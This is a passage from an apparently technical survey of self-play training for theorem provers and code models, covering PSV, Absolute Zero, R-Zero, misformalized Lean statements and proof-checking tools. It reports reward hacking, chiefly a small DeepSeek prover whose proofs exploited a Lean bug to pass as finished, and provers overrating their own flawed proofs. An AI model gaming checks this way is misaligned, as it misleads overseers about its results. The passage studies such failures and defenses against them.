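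This takes much more computation than asking a guide, because each reward requires a separate training run. *CompassPlay* rebuilt the method for programming tasks, where 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. Its own method, which scores each problem without a separate training run, took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps.

A fixed guide may not be enough for the hardest targets either, because the kind of problem that helps the prover changes as it improves. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the guide on records of which conjectures were followed by a proof of their target. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the share of rounds with a usable conjecture rose as the proof got closer. This would happen if the conjectures helped, but also if the prover were simply getting better at that kind of problem.

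### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li analyze mathematically when a prover and a conjecturer can keep increasing the number of theorems the prover can prove. They treat theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover under consideration has similar success rates on both. A prover "knows" a theorem if it succeeds with at least some fixed probability p, say 50%.

They make five assumptions:

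1. There is a starting collection of theorems with known proofs.
2. Training on a sample of theorems with known proofs produces a prover that knows nearly all theorems of the same kind, with at most a share ε of exceptions.
3. A prover's success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected, so that a fixed share of the links from any finite group of theorems lead out of the group.

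The conjecturer in their model simply takes a theorem from the current collection and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. If the prover has a 50% success rate on the first theorem, the third assumption guarantees at least a 25% success rate on the second. The prover will find a proof in about four attempts on average, and a checker can confirm it. Training on the new theorems raises the success rate on nearly all of them to at least 50%, and the next round moves one step further out.

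To state the fifth assumption exactly, count all the links of each theorem in a group, so that a link between two members counts twice and a link that leaves the group counts once. At least 1/κ of this total must come from links that leave, with the same constant κ for every finite group. Chen and Li prove that if ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially. Their lower bound is multiplied in every round by

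((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

One example is an infinite tree in which every theorem has four neighbours. For any finite group of theorems, at least half of the count comes from links that leave the group, so κ is 2 and ε must be below 12.5%. With ε at 5%, the bound grows by about 18% per round, or 27-fold in 20 rounds.

### A graph with a bottleneck

Now suppose there are ten algebra theorems, each a neighbour of the other nine, and ten geometry theorems linked in the same way. A single link joins one algebra theorem to one geometry theorem. The prover starts with only the algebra theorems.

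Counted as before, the algebra group's links total 91, and only one of them leaves the group. Any larger graph that contains this group therefore needs a κ of at least 91. The prover could then fail on no more than 0.006% of theorems after each round of training, and even with a perfect prover, the guaranteed growth would be only about 0.012% per round. A conjecturer moving at random inside the algebra group crosses to geometry about once in 91 steps. If the groups had 100 theorems each, it would cross about once in 9,900 steps.

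The number of known theorems is also a poor measure of how far a prover can go next. A prover that knows six algebra theorems, but not the one linked to geometry, can reach only the ten algebra theorems within one step. If the six are split evenly between algebra and geometry, it can reach all 20. Chen and Li measure the diversity of a prover's knowledge using the set of theorems within a few steps of something it knows.

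They also define a measure for the training data that puts a lower limit on this diversity. It takes the distribution of training theorems, lets it spread for τ random steps, and checks how evenly the result covers the graph:

Div(μ) = 1 / Σ (μ_τ(x)² / π(x))

Here μ_τ(x) is the share at theorem x after τ steps, and π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. For the two groups of ten with τ = 1, training only on algebra gives about 0.5, while training equally on both groups gives about 1, the maximum.

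Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise this measure, which favours links between groups. Take four groups of 100 theorems, where each theorem is linked to the other 99 in its group and to one counterpart in each of the other three groups. A random step leaves the group 3 times in 102, or about 3% of the time, while a step of the improved conjecturer leaves it about 75% of the time. Chen and Li have proved this only for a special class of graphs, but they believe something similar holds for other clustered graphs.

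### Do the assumptions hold for real mathematics?

The third and fourth assumptions are difficult to satisfy together. A small change in wording can turn an easy theorem into a hard one. Showing that x² + y² = z² has a solution in positive whole numbers is easy, since 3, 4 and 5 work, but proving that x³ + y³ = z³ has none is much harder. Chen and Li's definition allows for this, because such a pair wouldn't be neighbours. But then the conjecturer has to identify which changes keep the difficulty similar. It also has to list only true statements, whereas real conjecturers often write false ones.

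The experiment with CISPO suggests that the third assumption can fail for some provers. When a prover's success rates are nearly all 0 or 1, theorems it proves can't be neighbours of theorems it fails to prove, because their success rates differ too much. The conjecturer then has no path from one to the other.

Chen and Li give an example in which the third and fourth assumptions are plausible. Let g be a fixed element of a finite group, and let each theorem state that an element h is a power of g. The proof is the exponent. Multiplying h by g raises the exponent by one, so a prover can use the solution to one case to solve the next. However, these links connect the theorems in a circle, so a solved stretch grows by at most two theorems per round, one at each end. This is far from exponential growth, and finding the exponent for an arbitrary h can be extremely hard.

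Whether real mathematics has bottlenecks is an open question. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps 308,129 theorems, definitions and other items in Lean's main library, with 8.4 million links between them. Just over half of the links (50.9%) cross from one named section of the library to another. A link means that one item uses another, so even many links between subjects don't show that their theorems are similarly hard to prove. Lean inserts 74.2% of the links automatically, and one of the most used items, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself, which two theorems can share without being equally easy for a prover.

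Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers the number of theorems, not their value. Suppose a prover can prove P, and the conjecturer can use "or" to add any of ten other clauses, with repeats allowed. This gives ten provable statements with one added clause, a hundred with two and a thousand with three. If each statement is a neighbour of the ten that extend it by one clause, they form a tree that meets the connectivity condition. The number of known theorems could then grow exponentially while the prover learned no new mathematics. The diversity measure wouldn't prevent this, because on a well-connected graph it grows along with the number of theorems.

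Chen and Li's conjecturer is also simpler than a real one. It has no targets, it doesn't adapt to the current prover, and it works from one theorem at a time. As they point out, someone who knows that X implies Y and that Y implies Z might conjecture that X implies Z, but their model can't represent a step that combines two theorems. Such steps might let a real conjecturer get past a bottleneck that would hold up a random walk.

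## Self-play with the exact check removed or replaced by majority vote

In STP and SGS, Lean checked every proof, and only the choice of problems depended on estimates. Other self-play systems have weaker checks on the solutions. Wilf and colleagues built Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV) to write Rust programs. It normally has a sound check, but they also tested it without one. Absolute Zero runs Python code to find the right answers. R-Zero treats the model's own most common answer as correct.

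### A sorting program in Verus

A specification in PSV defines which inputs a program accepts and what must be true of its output. For sorting, the input can be any list of whole numbers, and the output must contain the same numbers in ascending order. If the specification required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

The program is ordinary Rust code, such as a loop that inserts each number in the right place among the earlier ones. The proof consists mostly of statements about what is true at each step, such as that after i steps the first i numbers are in order and the list still contains the numbers it started with. Verus turns all this into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver confirms them, the program sorts every list correctly. Verus may reject a correct loop if the proof leaves out a necessary statement.

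Wilf and colleagues give three unit tests for sorting, on the inputs [1, 2, 3], the empty list, and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program that returned [1, 2, 2, 3] for the last input and left every other list unchanged would pass all three.

### What new specifications added

PSV's solver, which writes the programs and proofs, is a coding model with 3 billion parameters. The proposer, which writes new specifications, sees 12 labelled examples at a time, three at each difficulty level, and is prompted equally often for each level. Its weights never change, so it adapts only through changes in the examples and their labels.

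This gives partial control over difficulty. The solver passed 55% of its attempts on specifications requested as easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, with a wide spread in each group. Requesting only hard specifications worked slightly worse than requesting an equal mix.

The table compares PSV with expert iteration on the original specifications alone. Dafny2Verus has 274 specifications, and the verified versions of MBPP and HumanEval have 78 and 85. Neither method trained on human-written solutions.

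| Starting specifications | Tested on | Expert iteration, pass@1 | PSV, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Dafny2Verus | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| Dafny2Verus | MBPP | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| Dafny2Verus | HumanEval | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| MBPP | MBPP | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 5.6% | 19.1% |

The largest gain was on MBPP, where expert iteration had only 78 problems to learn from. But PSV also made many more attempts because of the added specifications, so the comparison isn't at equal compute.

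Raising the number of specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased pass@1 on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading 4,000 new specifications over five rounds instead of one increased pass@1 from 28.0% to 46.9%. Some of that second gain may come from extra attempts, because the solver retries the whole list of specifications in every round.

### Training on every output

Wilf and colleagues then removed one part of PSV at a time. All versions started from Dafny2Verus. The last column averages pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on the three benchmarks.

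| Version | Dafny2Verus, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% | 40.9% |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Training on all outputs | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 27.9% |

Keeping the same examples in the prompt made the new specifications more repetitive. The share of unique ones fell from 45.3% to 29.3%, and the solver had less than half as many solvable specifications to train on. Even so, this did far less harm than training on unverified programs.

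Without verification, PSV did slightly worse than plain expert iteration, which averages 30.3% on the same nine scores. The new specifications therefore helped only when Verus filtered the solutions. This makes sense because a model's unfiltered outputs contain correct and incorrect programs in the proportions it already produces, so training on them shouldn't make correct programs more likely.

This experiment compares a sound filter (f = 0 in the false-acceptance formula) with no filter (f = 100%). Unit tests and learned graders fall in between, and Wilf and colleagues did not train PSV with either. They argue that a solver would learn to exploit unit tests, but the drop from 65.6% to 31.8% doesn't measure how much damage that would do.

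### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model both to write programming problems and to solve them. Each problem starts with a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then solves three kinds of task:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
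- Given a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs, write the program. Further examples, which the model hasn't seen, test the result.

Python can check the first two kinds of answer exactly for the given program. The third check is a set of unit tests, so it can accept a program that is wrong on untested inputs.

A problem also needs a definite answer. The system rejects programs that produce errors, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs in two runs. A program that prints something different once in a hundred runs will still pass the two-run check about 98% of the time.

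The reward for writing a problem is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For a coding model with 7 billion parameters, the average of its coding and mathematics scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on code. The combined average rose by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 5.7 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest model also seemed to stop improving on the kinds of task it trained on, while the larger models kept improving past 200 training steps.

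### R-Zero: the majority answer as the label

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check. One copy of a language model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and a second copy, the solver, answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label.

Suppose the ten answers to a question are 12 five times, 15 three times, and 8 and 20 once each. The label is 12. The challenger's reward is

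1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of answers that match the label, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Here p is ½, so the reward before the penalty is 1, the maximum. The question also enters the solver's training set, which keeps questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the correct answer less likely and the wrong one more likely.

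A majority vote can still be useful because it is often more accurate than a single answer. In a sample of 200 questions from the first round, the untrained model answered 48% correctly, while 79% of the majority labels were correct. Like tree search in Go, the vote therefore gives the model something better than its usual output to imitate.

The table follows a 4-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues used two stronger models, Gemini and GPT-4o, to estimate how many labels were correct. The two estimates come from different samples of questions, and both stronger models can be wrong.

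| Round | Average mathematics score | Correct labels, judged by Gemini | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score was falling by the fourth. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, the score peaked after one round, and only 32.6% of the model's labels were correct by the third. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets the answers from Python.

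Even so, R-Zero's best mathematics score was higher than Absolute Zero's on the same starting model, 49.1 compared with 46.4. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 53.7 and 52.7. The difference may be because R-Zero trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code. In a run of only three rounds, training on the tested subject may matter more than checking answers exactly.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the only reason R-Zero stops improving. The model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion model still improved in the third round, when 48.8% were correct. But wrong labels could still be the main cause, since fewer of them may be enough to harm a smaller model. A wrong label is also the model's own most common answer, so further rounds reinforce the error instead of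 averaging it out.

### Questions that have no answer

Some of R-Zero's questions can't have a correct label. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each round for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguous definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions because the solver's answers to them would rarely agree. But if a question has two natural readings, the solver may split its answers about evenly between them. The challenger then gets a high reward, because the solver's answers agree about as often as they would on a valid question of ideal difficulty.

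Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions cause harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions had the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired in the other. Scores were similar early in training, but the final averages were 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.2 in their tests, so almost the whole gain disappeared when 40% of the questions were invalid.

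R-Quest first trains the solver to mark invalid questions. The challenger then loses reward for a question if more than half of the solver's responses mark it invalid. A frozen copy of the original model also compares questions to detect repetition. The training labels still come from majority votes.

| | Untrained model | Best score | Score after round 10 | Majority answers correct on valid questions, round 10 |
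|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.2 | 49.1 (round 3) | 34.6 | 2.1% |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 51.9 (round 10) | 51.9 | 54.7% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero's labels were almost always wrong even on valid questions, so removing the invalid ones at that point would not have reversed its collapse. R-Quest did not collapse, but a version without its validity check did, late in training. A majority vote can therefore support at least ten rounds of training if something else controls the questions. But R-Quest scored above 49.1 in every round, including the first, so it gained less than three points in the next nine. It also had outside help at the start, when GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions.

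### Questions that repeat

The other problem Li and colleagues found is repetition. The five most common types of question made up 17% of R-Zero's training set in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording, and it had divided the largest type into 22 groups.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits, which requires the same equations as one about cars and wheels but shares little of its wording. R-Zero also compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. *R-Diverse* translates each question into a short program, compares the programs, and keeps those from earlier rounds for comparison. Its average mathematics score was 52.6 after five rounds, while R-Zero's had begun to decline after three.

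When Li, Huang and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons per question, R-Quest's questions became less repetitive, but its scores fell. They suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar questions.

Repetition may give early warning of a decline in accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round they trained a small language model on the questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. The difference fell to zero in the third round, while accuracy peaked in the fourth and began to decline in the ninth. Because this measures new text rather than new mathematics, it can indicate a problem without identifying the cause.

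In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi found that Absolute Zero's outputs also became less varied during training, despite its exact answers. The trained models beat the original ones when each had a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the models becoming more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, without becoming able to solve many new ones. When Chae and colleagues used R-Zero's reward for a 50% success rate in Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%.

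### The same task with and without exact answers

PSV, Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in task, starting model and scale, so their results can only suggest how much the check matters. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) held the task and starting model fixed and changed the checks. A model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. The reward for each prediction depended either on whether it matched the real output or on how many of the model's other 15 predictions agreed with it.

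Separately, in some runs they tested each program before adding it to the training set, and in others they accepted anything in the right format. As in Absolute Zero, a program passed the test if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every program that runs outputs a single whole number. The ranges in the table cover different rewards for writing programs.

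| Reward for predictions | Python, programs tested | Python, not tested | Artificial language, programs tested | Artificial language, not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement with other predictions | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Before training, the model predicted about 14% of the outputs correctly in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

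When the programs were tested, replacing exact answers with agreement lowered accuracy in Python by only four percentage points. Without testing, the model collapsed in Python even with exact answers, because the training set filled up with programs whose outputs depended on things like the internal ordering of a set. In the artificial language, which has no such programs, the model stayed near its starting accuracy with exact answers but fell well below it with agreement.

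Rewarding agreement led to collapse because the model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps in Python, its predictions agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Rewarding the model for writing programs that were hard according to the real outputs sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues think clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the predictions to converge on one answer.

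When the check accepted just 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until that error rate was much higher, so test scores alone would not have revealed the problem early.

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on which problems enter training than on how the model is rewarded for solving them. But their successful runs that rewarded agreement still used Python to reject bad programs, so they replaced the exact check on answers but kept a nearly exact check on questions. R-Zero has neither check, and a mathematics question in ordinary language can't be run to find out whether it has a definite answer. R-Quest's solver has to judge that, and after ten rounds it still failed to reject 14% of the invalid questions in a separate test set.

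## Wrong formal statements and faulty proof checks

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. A statement that doesn't is called a misformalization.

Take the claim that n² + n ≥ 2 for every positive whole number n. A translator might write it like this:

```
theorem at_least_two (n : ℕ) : 2 ≤ n ^ 2 + n := sorry
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The numbers in ℕ start at 0, and the translator has left out the condition that n is positive. The formal statement is therefore false, and a prover can disprove it in a line or two by setting n to 0. Small changes to the condition give very different statements:

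| Condition on n | What the statement covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, … | False, because it fails for 0 |
| `0 < n` | 1, 2, 3, … | True, as intended |
| `5 < n` | 6, 7, 8, … | True, but weaker than intended |
| `n < 0` | Nothing | True, because no number in ℕ is below 0 |

With the last condition, a prover can prove any conclusion at all, including 2 ≤ 0.

### Misformalizations in public collections

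Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements that *Formal Conjectures* lists as open problems. Some of the results were short disproofs of statements that misstated the intended conjecture. One of these statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces, which says that any space resembling the four-dimensional sphere in a certain loose sense must also match it in a stricter one. Mathematicians assume that such spaces are Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Lean version omitted this condition, and the claim fails for some non-Hausdorff spaces, so the disproof doesn't disprove the real conjecture.

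Other faults make a problem too easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a combinatorics problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period, and "smaller" included 0. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. The paper also cites Erdős problem 124, where an AI prover solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the flaw until the prover found a trivial proof.

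Lean's conventions cause some errors. Every operation has to return a value, so in ℕ, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. The same convention made the Lean translation of a textbook statement about groups of matrices false. The statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. One of three human reviewers still gave the translation 10 out of 10.

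A formal statement can also be wrong because it faithfully translates a wrong source. The source of one benchmark problem swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, so correcting the Lean code alone wouldn't help.

### Measured error rates

The matrix example comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often translations of 227 university-level statements were wrong. A statement can have several correct translations, so there was no answer key. A translation passed if it compiled in Lean and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample from another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases.

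The table gives shares of all 227 statements. Human reviewers confirmed the errors in the second row, and language models with access to Lean confirmed those in the other rows. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two systems.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled, rejected and confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback and other tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
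| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

For GPT-5.2 with tools, 54 of the 198 translations that compiled (27%) were confirmed errors. An expert also found three errors in a sample of 70 accepted translations. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 30% of those that compiled were wrong. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised model from 2025, did worse. It produced confirmed errors for 20.3% of the statements and accepted translations for less than 14%, so more than half of its compiling translations were wrong.

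Giving GPT-5.2 feedback from Lean, with no other tools, raised the number of its translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the test also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until Lean reports no errors can remove an error by changing what the translation means. *LeanSide* (2026) found the same problem in a system that translates students' proofs. Experts judged 2% of the translations of correct steps unfaithful, compared with 18% for incorrect steps. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system had silently corrected it to get the step to compile.

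The two newest models seem to make far fewer errors, although the test rejected 54 of their translations. Only four of those rejections were real errors according to the review. Most of the rest were mistakes by the judge. This is what one would expect when a fixed judge grades a better translator. Suppose a share e of the translations are wrong, and the judge wrongly accepts a share a of these and wrongly rejects a share r of the correct ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

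e(1 − a) / (e(1 − a) + (1 − e)r).

With a and r both at 10%, this is 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are.

The low error rates of the new models are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have been trained on them. In addition, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for defects that Lean itself can prove, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. In 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, they found 398 such defects. Half were unsound axioms in a single benchmark. The count isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap and this kind of program can't detect a true statement that doesn't express the intended problem.

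### What bad statements do to training

As a prover improves, it wastes a larger share of its compute on false statements. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 statements are false, and the prover stops attempting statements once it has proved them. At first, a third of its attempts go to false statements. After it has proved 1,500 of the 2,000 true statements, two-thirds of its attempts go to false ones.

Bailey and colleagues tried to remove wrong formal statements before training SGS. They had a prover attempt each statement eight times and its negation eight times, and dropped any statement whose negation it proved. They then had GPT-5 mini label a random 5,000 of the remaining statements as solvable, unsolvable or unknown. They removed the ones labeled unsolvable, which left 3,323.

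GPT-5 mini rejected a third of the statements even after the search for disproofs. That share would probably be lower in an unfiltered list, because Bailey and colleagues had already removed statements that provers found easy, all of which were provable. GPT-5 mini can also reject correct statements and accept wrong ones. Some of the targets that SGS never proved may be false, and more training would not help SGS prove those.

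GPT-5 mini was told to count statements with contradictory assumptions as solvable, so these statements stayed in. A prover usually learns little from them. If the contradiction is obvious, the prover soon proves the statement in most attempts, and methods like SGS stop training on it. Hidden contradictions are a bigger problem for systems that write their own conjectures. Suppose a conjecture assumes that x + y = 3 and x² + y² = 4 for real numbers x and y. This is impossible, because (x + y)² would be 9, but it can't exceed 2(x² + y²), which is 8. If the prover notices this in two attempts out of eight, the conjecture has a suitable pass rate whatever its conclusion. Training on the proof may make the prover better at finding contradictions, but not at the subject of the conclusion.

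The proofs that enter the training data are still valid even when the formal statements are wrong. This was also true when AlphaProof trained on unchecked translations. For example, a disproof of the faulty Poincaré statement is correct mathematics about non-Hausdorff spaces.

Wrong statements do more harm to test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 benchmark problems with proven defects and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. On the corrected versions, one solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, and scores on another benchmark fell after people repaired such statements. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are right.

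### Unfinished proofs that count as finished

The software around Lean's kernel can also fail and accept an invalid proof. The simplest case is a proof that still contains `sorry`. Lean compiles it with a warning, so a program that checks only for errors will count the theorem as proved. A file can also declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it.

Native evaluation is a less obvious risk. It lets Lean settle a calculation by running compiled code instead of evaluating it in the kernel. The result then depends on the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Moalla and colleagues discarded 35 accepted proofs from their runs of AxProverBase because the proofs relied on native evaluation.

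A prover has also exploited a bug in Lean. The first version of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. It presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used certain functions about the sizes of finite sets.

Some of those proofs were unfinished. They used a tactic meant for interactive use, which searches the library for helpful lemmas and leaves a placeholder in the proof. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but a bug suppressed the warning in certain cases, and the theorem never went through the usual kernel check. *LeanTree* (2025) identifies two of the published PutnamBench proofs as incomplete, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs across two benchmarks. DeepSeek's revised report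 describes the exploit and, according to Baba and colleagues, gives results with the bug fixed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later audited three provers and found successful proofs of this kind only from the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench.

The small model's training gave a reward of 1 for any proof that Lean accepted, so it may have reinforced the exploit. *LeanTree* suggests this but doesn't test it. Unlike a random checking error, such an exploit works every time the prover repeats it.

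### Checking the proof again

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of stricter checks. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the last check in the table for them.

| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Lean's normal check | Errors and missing steps in the theorem's own proof |
| List of the axioms used | Added axioms, and placeholders in any lemma the proof relies on |
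| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that entered the file without a kernel check |
| Comparison with a trusted original, using several kernels | Changed statements or definitions, and bugs in a single kernel |

SafeVerify, the validation tool in h1, combines most of these. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes a compiled file with the original statements and another with the submitted proofs. It checks that the second file proves what the first states, replays the proofs through the kernel, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Moalla and colleagues also compiled each submission in a fresh environment without network access, so that a prover couldn't tamper with the original file.

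Comparator, a similar tool from Lean's developers, can run a proof through several independently written kernels. A false proof would then have to exploit an error that all of them share. Using several kernels is practical because a kernel is small compared with the rest of the system. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator doesn't address bugs like the one in the DeepSeek case, but according to the current manual, it catches theorems that bypass the kernel.

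Comparing a submission with the original statement doesn't help if the original leaves too much open. Some formal problems ask the prover to fill in an answer, such as the largest number with a certain property. The prover can define its answer as "the largest number with this property" and then prove that the two are equal, which is true but doesn't solve the problem. Moalla and colleagues didn't count such solutions, and fixed the answer in advance where they could.

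### How exact the check is in practice

With a current version of Lean and these tools, a submission can be wrongly accepted only if Lean's logic is flawed, every kernel shares a bug, or there is a fault in the comparison tool or the sandbox that isolates the submission. This makes the check close enough to exact for training. But no tool can establish that the trusted file states the right problem, so someone who wants the answer to a particular question still has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.

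Games largely avoid mistranslated problem statements because the rules themselves define the intended task. A game also has only one set of rules, which people can test over millions of games, whereas each theorem translated into a formal language can have its own mistake.

A program's rules can differ from the ones people have in mind. The first attack on KataGo relied on a scoring rule used in computer Go. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's stranded stones were dead and remove them before counting, in which case KataGo would have won.

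## Natural-language proofs graded by a trained model

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof assistant with a grader, a language model trained to find faults in written proofs, and used the grader's scores to train the prover. This avoids misformalization, because the problem stays in its original wording. But the grader can make mistakes, and the prover can learn to exploit them.

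An answer key would not be enough, because a faulty argument can reach the right number and many problems ask for a proof, with no final answer to compare. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

### Training the grader and checking its reports

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

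The grader writes a report on the faults it finds and then gives a score. Its reward is

1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|.

This reward does not depend on what the grader's report says. Suppose a proof divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the mathematicians gave it a score of 0. A grader that also gives 0, but whose report cites a missing case that the proof covers, gets the full reward. It may have learned to recognise what bad proofs look like without finding their errors.

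To correct this, the mathematicians also scored some of the grader's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model on those scores to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the grader's score, a step called meta-verification. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating of its report. On proofs held out from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader scored proofs as accurately as before. But the second model produced those ratings, so part of the rise may come from reports that it rates highly without their being better.

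### Rewarding the prover for judging its own proofs

When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof, a report on that proof and a score, and its reward is

0.76 × (grader's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × (rating of the report).

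The table gives the reward when the report gets the top rating.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve a problem does better to say so than to present a flawed proof as correct. It does better still to find and fix the flaw before giving its final answer.

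The formula compares the score the prover gives the proof with the grader's score, which may be wrong. If the grader misses a fatal error, the prover receives a reward of 1 for calling the proof correct and only 0.76 for pointing out the error.

### Labels without mathematicians

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the human scores with extra computation, in three steps:

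1. The grader writes many independent reports on each proof.
2. For every report of a fault, the second check runs several times, and the report counts as valid if most of the runs confirm it.
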